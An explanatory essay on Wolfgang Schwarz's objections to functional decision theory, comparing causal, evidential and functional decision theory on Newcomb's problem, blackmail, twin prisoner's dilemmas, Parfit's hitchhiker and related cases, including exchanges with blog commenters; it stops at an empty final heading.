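# Wolfgang Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory in blackmail, Newcomb and twin cases

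## The three theories and the cases in dispute

Decision theory studies how a person should choose, given what she believes and wants. On all three theories discussed here, the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two established theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed the third, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under FDT, you should choose as if you were settling the output of your decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it.

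In a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explained why he rejects the theory. According to his University of Edinburgh profile page, he joined the philosophy department there in 2015 after many years as a post-doc at the Australian National University, and decision theory is one of his main subjects. In a 2019 post, *Why would you do that?*, he wrote that he is "generally happy with Causal Decision Theory" and that none of the alleged counterexamples to it impress him, though he worries about how exactly to spell the theory out.

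### How the post came about

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. It had already been revised once, but he thought it still had serious problems and advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions. They rejected the paper instead, which he called understandable. He normally keeps his referee reports private, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares are well known outside academia (Yudkowsky especially, for his writing on the website Less Wrong) and because he wanted to explain why their theory has trouble gaining acceptance among academic philosophers.

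He also wanted to explain why he thinks the theory is wrong, "which is a separate point". In the first part of the post, he argues against FDT, largely through particular decision problems. In the second, he reproduces complaints from the referee report and says explicitly that disagreement was not a reason to reject the paper: "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers." He thinks a publishable paper makes a significant point, states it clearly, places itself correctly in the literature and supports its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper met only the first of these criteria.

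Some of Schwarz's complaints concern scholarship and exposition. He objected that the paper slides between two questions, what would happen if the agent took one box and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. He also criticized it for not discussing close predecessors, such as Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. (The public version does list a 1994 article by Gauthier among its forerunners.) A supporter of FDT could accept these complaints and revise the paper without giving up the theory. Schwarz also complained that the paper gives no method for working out what would be the case if FDT had a different output. This is harder to treat as a problem of presentation, because without a method it may be unclear what the theory recommends at all.

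### Newcomb's problem under each theory

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time in similar cases has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. The contents of the boxes will not change.

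According to EDT, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her choosing it, given everything she knows. Her evidence stays fixed, but everything that correlates with her act varies with it, whatever the source of the correlation. If she one-boxes, the chance that box B is full is 99%, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (The paper prints $999,000, which is a slip.) If she two-boxes, the chance of a full box is 1%, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected utility whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

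According to CDT, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects she expects to be best, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts CDT with EDT by how the probabilities of outcomes depend on the option chosen. In CDT this dependence must be causal, while in EDT it can be merely evidential. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B were fixed in the past, so the agent gives "box B is full" the same probability, *p*, whichever act she is considering. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for any value of *p*. The agent therefore takes both boxes, and since the predictor can follow this reasoning too, she will usually find box B empty.

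In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz supports the causal verdict by imagining a friend who has seen inside the closed box and will signal which choice is better for you. She will signal "take both" if the box is empty, since $1,000 beats nothing, and also if it is full. You know her advice before she gives it, so you can follow it even if she does not exist. On this view, one-boxers reject an option they already know to be better in light of all the facts.

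FDT agrees with EDT about what to do here, and about the numbers, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think of an agent's reasoning as carrying out a decision function, a mathematical function from beliefs, goals and observations to an act. They compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but if both work properly, both display 7336 because they compute the same sum. The predictor is related to the agent in the same way, because she has an accurate model of the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. The act and the prediction depend on the same function, and both would be different if its output were different.

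The FDT agent supposes that her decision function outputs "one-box" or "two-box", lets the prediction change to match, and holds fixed whatever does not depend on the function. This gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The causal theorist objects that two-boxing always brings $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is true only if you change the act while keeping the prediction fixed, and whether to keep it fixed is what is in dispute.

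In symbols, let *V* be the value of the outcome and *a* an act. The three theories then maximise:

- EDT: E(*V* | act = *a*)
- CDT: E(*V* | do(act = *a*))
- FDT: E(*V* | do(output of the decision function = *a*))

The "do" operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates only the variables downstream of it in a graph of dependencies. CDT uses a graph of causal arrows. FDT needs a graph that also has arrows from the function's output to every act and prediction that depends on it, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they do not know how to construct such graphs in general. FDT also has to suppose that the function has a different output, which is impossible because a mathematical function has its outputs necessarily. Such a supposition is called counterpossible.

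A second problem shows how FDT differs from EDT. In Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes people both to love smoking and, 99% of the time, to develop a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The probabilities match those of Newcomb's problem, and the simple form of EDT recommends not smoking because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking. FDT does so because the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so supposing a different output from her decision function does not change her chance of having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the example as contrived and grant that defenders of EDT have a reply, but it distinguishes a correlation that comes from prediction from one that is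 merely statistical.

### Schwarz's three cases

In Blackmail, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she blackmails him, he can either pay her hush money or refuse and expose her as a blackmailer, which also makes his indiscretion public and hurts them both. Schwarz first gives only the order of Donald's preferences, which is no blackmail, then paying, then exposure. Stormy can foresee how Donald will respond, and blackmails him only if she expects him to pay. When Schwarz argues from the case, he adds that the blackmailer's predictions are extremely reliable but not infallible, and that the victim is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot earn him a useful reputation.

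In the second case, a prisoner's dilemma with a twin, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each serves 5 years. If both stay silent, each serves 1 year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10 years. Neither cares what happens to the other. Confessing shortens Twinky's own sentence whatever the clone does, but the clone will very probably do the same as Twinky. David Lewis showed in 1979 that a dilemma of this kind has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with staying silent corresponding to one-boxing.

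The third case is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, so the participant can see what is in both boxes before she chooses. The left box contains $1,000. The right box contains $1,000,000 if a demon who is very good at predicting expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Yudkowsky and Soares's slightly more specific version, the million is there if and only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*.

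The theories recommend the following:

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Confess | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Two-box | Two-box | One-box |

FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT on Blackmail and the transparent boxes, but agrees with EDT on the twin case. EDT's recommendation depends on what the agent already knows. Twinky does not know what her clone will do, so her own silence would be good evidence of the clone's silence, and EDT recommends silence as long as she is more than about 71% sure that they will choose alike. In the other two cases, the agent already knows what the choice would otherwise be evidence of. Donald knows he is facing a blackmailer, and the news that he pays is better than the news that he ruins himself. An agent who sees that the right-hand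 box is full gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only that one. EDT therefore recommends paying and taking both boxes, as CDT does.

An FDT agent instead treats what she sees as an input to her decision function. She asks which output for that input would be best, taking into account how the output affects whether she would have made that observation. If the output for being blackmailed is to refuse, a good predictor will probably leave her alone. If the output for seeing two full boxes is to leave the $1,000 behind, she will probably see two full boxes.

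The FDT column needs two qualifications. First, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is sufficiently reliable. A commenter pointed out in 2022 that FDT would pay a small demand from a more fallible blackmailer, and Schwarz agreed, saying he had a highly reliable one in mind. Second, in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the transparent boxes, FDT recommends one-boxing if the agent sees that box B is full and taking both boxes if the agent sees that it is empty.

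The reasoning behind one-boxing with visible boxes also seems to appeal to people who aren't decision theorists. In a later entry under *Posts on: Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes teaching the ordinary Newcomb problem to undergraduates and finding that few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT does. Many were moved by the thought that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the million is there, and agreed after some discussion that this reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes.

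### What each side takes as its starting point

Both sides agree that most one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers with a thousand. Schwarz starts from the claim, which he calls "standard lore" in decision theory, that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. If Donald were known to be someone who would ruin himself out of spite, Stormy would not blackmail him. If Twinky and her clone irrationally stayed silent, each would spend 1 year in prison instead of 5. When a commenter suggested that it only helps to be *considered* irrational, Schwarz replied that, in a sense, these people would also be better off if they really were irrational and always had been. He sees no contradiction here, because a disposition can bring you rewards even if the act it leads to is the wrong choice.

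Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation of rationality from success. They propose to judge a decision theory by "utility achieved", the amount its followers could expect to get on average if they faced a problem repeatedly. By that standard, CDT does poorly in Newcomb's problem and the simple form of EDT does poorly in the smoking lesion problem, so a person could do better than either theory by switching between them at the right moments. Yudkowsky and Soares want a single rule that does well in both problems. They argue that anyone, whatever theory she holds, would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because the daughter will get more of what she wants out of life. They think it would therefore be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents had reason to hide from their children.

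## Blackmail and transparent boxes: whether to act on what you already know

Schwarz's first objection concerns blackmail. In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer would probably have left you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant, since you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

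Schwarz clarifies that the blackmailer is fallible, so a follower of FDT can still be blackmailed, and that no similar cases will follow, so refusing saves you only $1 and ruins you.

Schwarz admits that this is "not much of an objection". He thinks it would be insane not to pay, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay, and he says neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. The case shows what FDT commits you to, and some people accept that commitment.

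### When FDT refuses and when it pays

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case with larger sums, which they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

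When the letter arrives, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent instead compares two possible outputs of her decision function for the input "I have received the letter". If the output is to pay, the blackmailer foresees this, sends the letter and collects $1,000. If the output is to refuse, the blackmailer foresees that and sends nothing. The agent prefers to lose nothing, so she refuses.

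If the blackmailer can make mistakes, a policy of refusing has a cost. Suppose she demands an amount *D* and threatens a harm *H*. She always blackmails people who would pay, and with probability *e* she mistakenly blackmails someone who would refuse. An agent whose output is to pay loses *D*. An agent whose output is to refuse loses *e* × *H* on average. FDT therefore refuses only if

*e* × *H* < *D*, or equivalently *e* < *D*/*H*.

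In Mechanical Blackmail, *D*/*H* is $1,000/$1,000,000, so FDT refuses only if the error rate is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, at which refusing costs $900 on average and FDT still refuses. They then say the agent pays if the error rate is 0.011%. This must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. A rate of 0.11% would fit, since refusing would then cost $1,100.

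For a demand of $1 against the same harm, the error rate has to be below one in a million. (If the blackmailer also overlooks some people who would pay, *e* becomes the rate at which she blackmails refusers divided by the rate at which she blackmails payers.)

James, the commenter who raised this point with Schwarz in October 2022, thought the example relied on the intuition that the size of the demand matters. If a blackmailer threatens $100,000 of harm, you should probably pay $1 but not $99,000. James pointed out that FDT can imply the same thing, and that with an exact description of the blackmailer, it determines how small a demand must be for the agent to pay. On James's figures, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the error rate is below one in 100,000, but refuses to pay $99,000 at any error rate below 99%. A CDT agent pays in both cases because each demand is smaller than the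 harm.

James called this a major mistake in the post. Schwarz granted the point but asked where the major mistake was, since FDT still refuses if the blackmailer is reliable enough. The formula supports him, since for any demand above zero there is an error rate low enough for FDT to refuse.

The formula also limits what the example can show. Real blackmailers are far more likely than one in a million to threaten someone who would refuse, so FDT would pay them the $1. A reader who finds it obvious that you should pay may be thinking of a blackmailer like that, and then her reaction doesn't count against FDT. To test the theory, she has to imagine a blackmailer whose predictions almost never fail and ask whether you should still obviously pay.

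Schwarz's objection also applies with less extreme numbers. In the example with a 0.09% error rate, the FDT agent is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake about her, yet she loses $1,000,000 rather than pay $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly say that she refuses in this case too, even if she does badly in the world she actually observes. They defend this because "it's advantageous to be *the kind* of agent that makes such decisions".

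### Whether the losing situation can arise

Some defenders of FDT reply that its followers never face the situation in which they do badly. In January 2019, a commenter on Schwarz's post argued that this situation is logically impossible if the blackmailer is infallible. Such a blackmailer threatens only people who will pay, so nobody she threatens will refuse. If the blackmailer is fallible, the commenter said, the situations in which FDT does worse are less likely than those in which it does better.

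Schwarz replied that he had meant the predictors in his examples to be fallible, so nothing in them is impossible. This answers the first half of the comment. The clarification matters because a perfect blackmailer would never send the letter to someone who would refuse, so FDT's advice would have no victims. His $1 case needs an error rate above zero but low enough that FDT recommends refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, this means that a person who would refuse receives the threat less than one time in a million.

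Schwarz agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test of a decision theory. Setting that dispute aside, the rarity of a situation does not tell you what to do in it. A surgeon who meets a one-in-a-million complication still has to decide how to treat it. Defenders of FDT must also claim that the right act in a rare case depends on how often a policy of acting that way would lead to that case.

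A Less Wrong commenter, dxu, tried to support something like this claim, and another commenter pointed Schwarz to the argument in May 2020. dxu argued that an outcome can depend on something that never happens. Suppose a superintelligence predicts whether you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess and gives you $500 if it predicts that you would. No one plays the game, but whether you get the money depends on how it would have gone. The game could also be described from the point of view of the hypothetical you who is playing it.

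dxu thinks the same is true of blackmail. Schwarz assumes that the "you" in his story is the real you, but the story does not say why the blackmailer has threatened you. If you pay, you are almost certainly the real person. If you refuse, you are very probably a counterfactual version of yourself in a world that is unlikely to exist. On this view, your decision helps determine which of the two you are, and it is better to be the hypothetical person who refuses than the real one who pays.

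Schwarz did not think this was a clear way of putting the point. "I am sure that I am the real version of myself", he wrote, and nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought dxu probably meant that a refusal in the imagined situation helps explain why the real person rarely faces it. But he did not agree that this is relevant to rational choice, and he found no argument in the comment that it is. He accepted the assumption that dxu wanted to expose, that how you came to be in a situation generally has no bearing on what you should do in it.

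The argument would be stronger if the blackmailer made her predictions by running a conscious simulation of you, because you might then be unsure whether you were the person or the simulation. If you were the simulation, your refusal would cause the blackmailer to leave the real person alone. So if you cared about that person, CDT could also recommend refusing, depending on how likely you thought it was that you were the simulation. This case would therefore not be a reason to prefer FDT. A blackmailer can also predict people well without simulating anyone, perhaps just by knowing them.

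### Leaving $1,000 in plain sight

FDT reasons in the same way about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent gives up a visible gain instead of accepting a visible loss. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the prediction concerns what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate and that the agent would take both boxes if she saw that box B was empty. By FDT's reckoning, the two possible outputs for the input "both boxes are full" have these values:

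- **One-box:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- **Two-box:** 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent who sees a million dollars in box B therefore values taking both boxes at only $11,000. When she imagines two-boxing, she imagines that she would probably have seen an empty box and that her reasoning about a full one would have taken place only in the predictor's model of her. She believes that box B is full, but she does not hold this fixed when she compares her options.

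Schwarz thinks an agent should hold fixed what she already knows. When the boxes are transparent, she can see for herself that two-boxing brings $1,000 more, so she doesn't need a friend to look into the box.

It also matters whether the agent sees a full or an empty right-hand box. In his exposition of FDT, Schwarz supposes "without loss of generality" that the box contains a million, but in his referee report he supposes, again without loss of generality, that it is empty. In the report, he says that CDT recommends taking both boxes, since you would otherwise get nothing, and he presents Yudkowsky and Soares as committed to saying that you would find a million if you took only the empty box.

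A CDT agent takes both boxes whichever of these he supposes, but an FDT agent's choice depends on it. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, only the agent's response to a full box affects the prediction. Her response to an empty box cannot help to fill it, so an FDT agent who sees an empty box takes both.

Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box if she expects the agent to one-box on seeing it *empty*. If the agent's output for an empty box is to one-box, there is a 99% chance that the box is full, in which case she can safely take both boxes, because her response to a full box no longer matters. This is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. If her output for an empty box is to two-box, she can expect only $11,000. FDT's recommendations are now reversed:

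| The predictor fills the box if she expects one-boxing on seeing | FDT's choice on seeing a full box | FDT's choice on seeing an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| a full box | One-box | Two-box |
| an empty box | Two-box | One-box |

Schwarz's demon fills the box if she has predicted that the participant will one-box, but Schwarz does not say what the participant sees in the predicted scenario. This doesn't matter for participants who would make the same choice whatever they saw. But if someone would one-box on seeing a million and two-box on seeing nothing, either prediction would be correct, so Schwarz's wording doesn't settle whether the demon fills the box.

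His argument from the empty box therefore fails against the version of the problem in the published paper. He also says that CDT does better than FDT when the right-hand box is empty, but under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, followers of both theories leave with $1,000. His main objection still holds, because FDT turns down a visible $1,000 when the right-hand box is full. Under the other rule, FDT's advice looks even stranger, because an agent who sees $1,000 in one box and nothing in the other takes the empty box.

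### Precommitment, information and the hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one-boxing may seem strange when the boxes are transparent, but they give several arguments for it. One is that followers of FDT get more utility on average, an argument that depends on how success should be measured. The other arguments do not start from average results, although Yudkowsky and Soares think those results are what give them force.

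They argue from precommitment that CDT and EDT agents with advance notice of the problem would both bind themselves to one-boxing. If it is rational to bind yourself to an act, they say, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Precommitting takes foresight and can use up resources, whereas an FDT agent just does what she would have committed to. They add that, by CDT's own standard, an agent should stop using CDT for future problems of this kind, and they doubt that such a theory can be the correct theory of rational choice. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this consequence and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

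A causal decision theorist can consistently hold that you should bind yourself in advance but that, if you haven't, you should not act as though you had. Binding yourself before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box, while one-boxing afterwards only causes you to lose $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that an early commitment in Newcomb's problem *causes* the agent to have a better chance of the million. The argument that you should act as though you had committed therefore persuades only those who already think this causal difference doesn't matter.

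In a later essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who has made this commitment refuses to pay the blackmailer, as an FDT agent does, but she refuses out of loyalty to her past self and does not have to believe that refusing is the rational choice when the threat comes. Schmied does not think this is ultimately the best account, but thinks it makes FDT's recommendations easier to accept.

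Schwarz could agree with much of this, since he already accepts that it can be better to be disposed to act irrationally. But if someone is already holding the letter and has never made the commitment, the proposal gives her no reason to refuse, although under FDT she should still refuse.

The argument from the value of information starts from a common principle in economics, that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. In this problem, an EDT agent would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. If she can see the boxes, she knows she will two-box when they are full, and she expects about $11,000. If she cannot see them, she is in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she one-boxes and expects $990,000.

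This result is awkward for EDT but does not count against Schwarz. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them, so seeing inside does not make her worse off, and Yudkowsky and Soares direct the argument only at EDT.

Parfit's hitchhiker is harder for Schwarz. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, since she is already safe. An agent who knows she will keep it cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her behind. FDT recommends paying, so an agent who follows it can make the promise honestly, and the driver takes her.

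Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as the transparent boxes. In both, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if they predict that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yet many people think the agent should pay the driver, while the most common view is that she should take both boxes. They suggest that the difference may come from how the cases are described, since one story makes the money vivid and the other makes death in the desert vivid. An agent who doesn't pay the driver also betrays someone who saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

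Schwarz's post does not discuss the hitchhiker, but his principle applies to that case too. If you should pay the blackmailer because she has already made the threat, then you should keep the $1,000 you promised the driver because she has already rescued you. Schwarz could partly answer that the intuition in favour of paying may reflect ordinary honesty, since a CDT agent who cares more about keeping her word than about $1,000 will pay. The case tests CDT only if the hitchhiker cares about nothing except her money and her survival. Anyone who still thinks she should pay has a reason to doubt Schwarz's principle.

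### How much an intuition about a case can show

Schwarz puts the burden of proof on FDT because, as he told another critic, a counter-intuitive hypothesis needs better arguments than an intuitive one. He was willing to bet that most people would agree with him about blackmail and the transparent boxes. The bet looks risky for the boxes, because many of his own one-boxing students extended their reasoning to the transparent version. He has a better case on blackmail, where even dxu, who thinks he is wrong, grants that it is natural to treat the past as irrelevant once the threat has arrived.

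DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, questions whether such verdicts are evidence. The essay describes a friend who finds it intuitively obvious that he should play a casino game whose odds he cannot work out, and who then assigns high probabilities to winning because that would justify playing. DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists make a similar mistake when they choose a theory because it yields the verdicts they like. Judging that you should do something just means judging that you have decisive reasons to do it, so the judgement cannot be a further reason. A strong intuition may help you find the reasons behind it, but those reasons have to be convincing on their own.

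One could reply that our verdicts may be sensitive to reasons we cannot yet state. DiGiovanni accepts that this is possible but sees little evidence of it in such cases, since no one has a track record of checking verdicts about them. Philosophers more often hold that verdicts and principles can support each other. On that view, Schwarz's "Of course you should pay!" has some weight, and so does the verdict that the hitchhiker should pay the driver.

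On DiGiovanni's stricter standard, neither verdict has any weight of its own, but Schwarz still has an argument. He thinks that if you already know everything relevant to what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you more. Many people find this general principle convincing before they have heard of predictors or blackmailers. Yudkowsky and Soares have to reject it. They argue that if you acted differently, a good predictor would have predicted differently. DiGiovanni is wary of a related move, in which people come to see themselves as algorithms because this supports cooperating with a twin. To justify accepting ruin to save $1, that view of the agent needs support independent of the verdicts it leads to.

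## The twin prisoner's dilemma and the question of whose followers do better

Blackmail and the transparent boxes are awkward for FDT because the agent has to set aside something she can see. The twin case has no such feature. Twinky and her clone are in separate cells, and neither knows what the other will do. The table gives Twinky's sentence in years, followed by her clone's:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
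|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Twinky confesses | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

A CDT agent compares the rows one column at a time, because her choice cannot causally affect the clone's. Confessing saves her 1 year if the clone stays silent and 5 years if the clone confesses. Confessing therefore *dominates* silence, meaning that it is better whatever the clone does. This is true however alike the two are, so a CDT agent confesses even if she is certain that the clone will do the same. The clone reasons the same way, so both serve 5 years.

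An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about the clone's. Let *q* be the probability that they choose alike. If she stays silent, she expects *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10 − 9*q* years. If she confesses, she expects *q* × 5 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 5*q* years. Silence is better when 10 − 9*q* < 5*q*, that is, when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At 99%, she expects 1.09 years if she stays silent and 4.95 if she confesses.

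The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, so the threshold is again 50.05%. Schwarz's prison sentences require more similarity because staying silent turns out so badly if the clone confesses.

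An FDT agent also stays silent, because she thinks that she and her clone are following the same reasoning, so they will both do whatever it concludes. An EDT agent stays silent because silence would be good news. The two theories would disagree if the other prisoner were a stranger and police records showed that prisoners arrested on the same day usually choose alike, by pure coincidence. An EDT agent who trusted the records enough would stay silent, but an FDT agent would confess because the stranger's choice doesn't depend on her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such coincidences to two calculators that both happen to be pink, where one would still be pink even if the other had been green.

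Schwarz at first called FDT's advice "insane" in all three of his cases. After a critic objected, he withdrew the word for the twin case, which he called tricky because it is a Newcomb problem. He still thought that FDT's advice was wrong and that Twinky should confess. In a 2021 post, *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Schwarz discusses Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT and thinks that the only realistic Newcomb problems are prisoner's dilemmas. EDT recommends cooperating in these and CDT recommends defecting, and Schwarz comments that "neither answer is obviously wrong."

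### Three pilots who want the same thing

In a related case, Schwarz found CDT's own advice troubling. In November 2022, a commenter called D described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that obeys the majority, so that no single autopilot can change its course. In *The three pilots problem for CDT*, Schwarz turned this into a story about a spaceship. You are one of three pilots who vote independently on whether to continue to Betelgeuse or divert to a service station, and the ship diverts only if at least two of you vote for it. There is a small chance that cosmic rays have hit a pilot and made her vote at random, in which case the ship should divert so that she can get treatment. You know that they haven't hit you. All three pilots have the same goals and information.

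A CDT pilot notices that her vote matters only if the other two disagree. Since they have the same goals and information, they will disagree only if cosmic rays have hit one of them, in which case it is best to divert. So she votes to divert. Every healthy pilot reasons this way, so the ship always diverts, even though it almost never needs to.

An EDT pilot treats her own vote as strong evidence of how the other healthy pilots will vote, so she votes to continue. Schwarz gives a value of 10 to arriving with everyone healthy, 1 to diverting when someone needs treatment, and 0 to the other outcomes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of the other two needs treatment. If all healthy pilots vote to continue, the expected value is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. If they all vote to divert, it is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. FDT should also recommend continuing, since the healthy pilots share a decision function.

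Schwarz agreed with D that, intuitively, the pilots should continue, and called CDT's apparent advice "at first glance, perplexing". He then found what he called a tiny loophole. The argument for diverting assumes that two healthy pilots never disagree. If each has a very small chance of voting the other way, they will occasionally disagree, and then a third vote to continue is worth 10. On Schwarz's figures, this exactly balances the case for diverting if healthy pilots vote to continue with probability 0.9995. No pilot can then do better by changing her vote alone, so this is an equilibrium.

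Every healthy pilot diverting is also an equilibrium, so CDT pilots can count on reaching Betelgeuse only if rational agents must choose the best available equilibrium. Schwarz is inclined to accept this further rule. The rule doesn't help Twinky, because confessing dominates silence, so mutual confession is the only equilibrium.

### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares reject dominance as a neutral test. To show that confessing dominates, you have to imagine Twinky choosing differently while her clone's choice stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If the clone's choice changes along with Twinky's, silence is better. They conclude that every theory has its own notion of dominance, and that it is better to compare how much utility each theory's followers achieve. In the twin case, two FDT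 agents serve 1 year each, while two CDT agents serve 5 years each.

Schwarz replies that this comparison isn't neutral either, because the winner depends on what you measure. Take Mechanical Blackmail again, with an error rate of 0.09%, and imagine 10,000 people who would refuse and 10,000 who would pay:

| | People who would refuse | People who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Number who receive the threat | 9 | 10,000 |
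| Total loss | $9 million | $10 million |
| Average loss across the group | $900 | $1,000 |
| Loss per person threatened | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The refusers do slightly better on average across the population, but among people holding the letter, the payers do a thousand times better. Schwarz thinks it is a "somewhat more adequate test" than the population average to compare the theories over many different decision problems, ignoring how the agent came to face each one. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits he cannot prove that his test is better.

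James, the commenter who had argued with Schwarz about the size of the blackmailer's demand, proposed treating thought experiments like software unit tests. The decision theory is a program that takes a problem and returns a strategy, and the problem is a program that takes a strategy and returns a score. James claimed that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz answered that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails all the tests in his post. In James's design, the scoring program settles this in advance. It counts the threats that a strategy prevents if it scores the whole strategy for blackmail, but not if it starts after you have received the letter.

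Schwarz gives his fullest account of the problem in *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021). He argues that comparing how well followers of different theories do matters only if they face the same choice. In his example, he hosts a dinner at which CDT's supporters choose from a five-star menu, while EDT's supporters choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. CDT's supporters eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory. He thinks Newcomb's problem is similar, since one-boxers who leave with $1,000,000 had a choice between that and $1,001,000, while two-boxers who leave with $1,000 had a choice between that and nothing.

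The same reasoning applies to the twins. Someone whose clone stays silent chooses between 0 and 1 years in prison, and someone whose clone confesses chooses between 5 and 10. On Schwarz's view, the FDT agent gets the better pair of options but picks the worse of the two, serving 1 year instead of 0.

But this assumes that two people face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, including what the clone does. Schwarz says Ahmed instead counts choices as the same if the agents have the same information, and by that standard one-boxers do better in the ordinary Newcomb problem. FDT's supporters go further and group together people who see different things in the transparent boxes. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his own way of sorting choices without assuming what is in dispute, but thinks the others can't justify theirs without doing so either. He concludes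 that arguments from who ends up richer "always beg the question".

He also uses a bet described by Frank Arntzenius to show that long-run success doesn't consistently favour EDT. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you choose, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever you hear, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. EDT agents therefore lose 70 cents per game on average, while CDT agents bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents. Anyone who rejects CDT because one-boxers get rich should also count this against EDT.

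### Which agent an engineer would build

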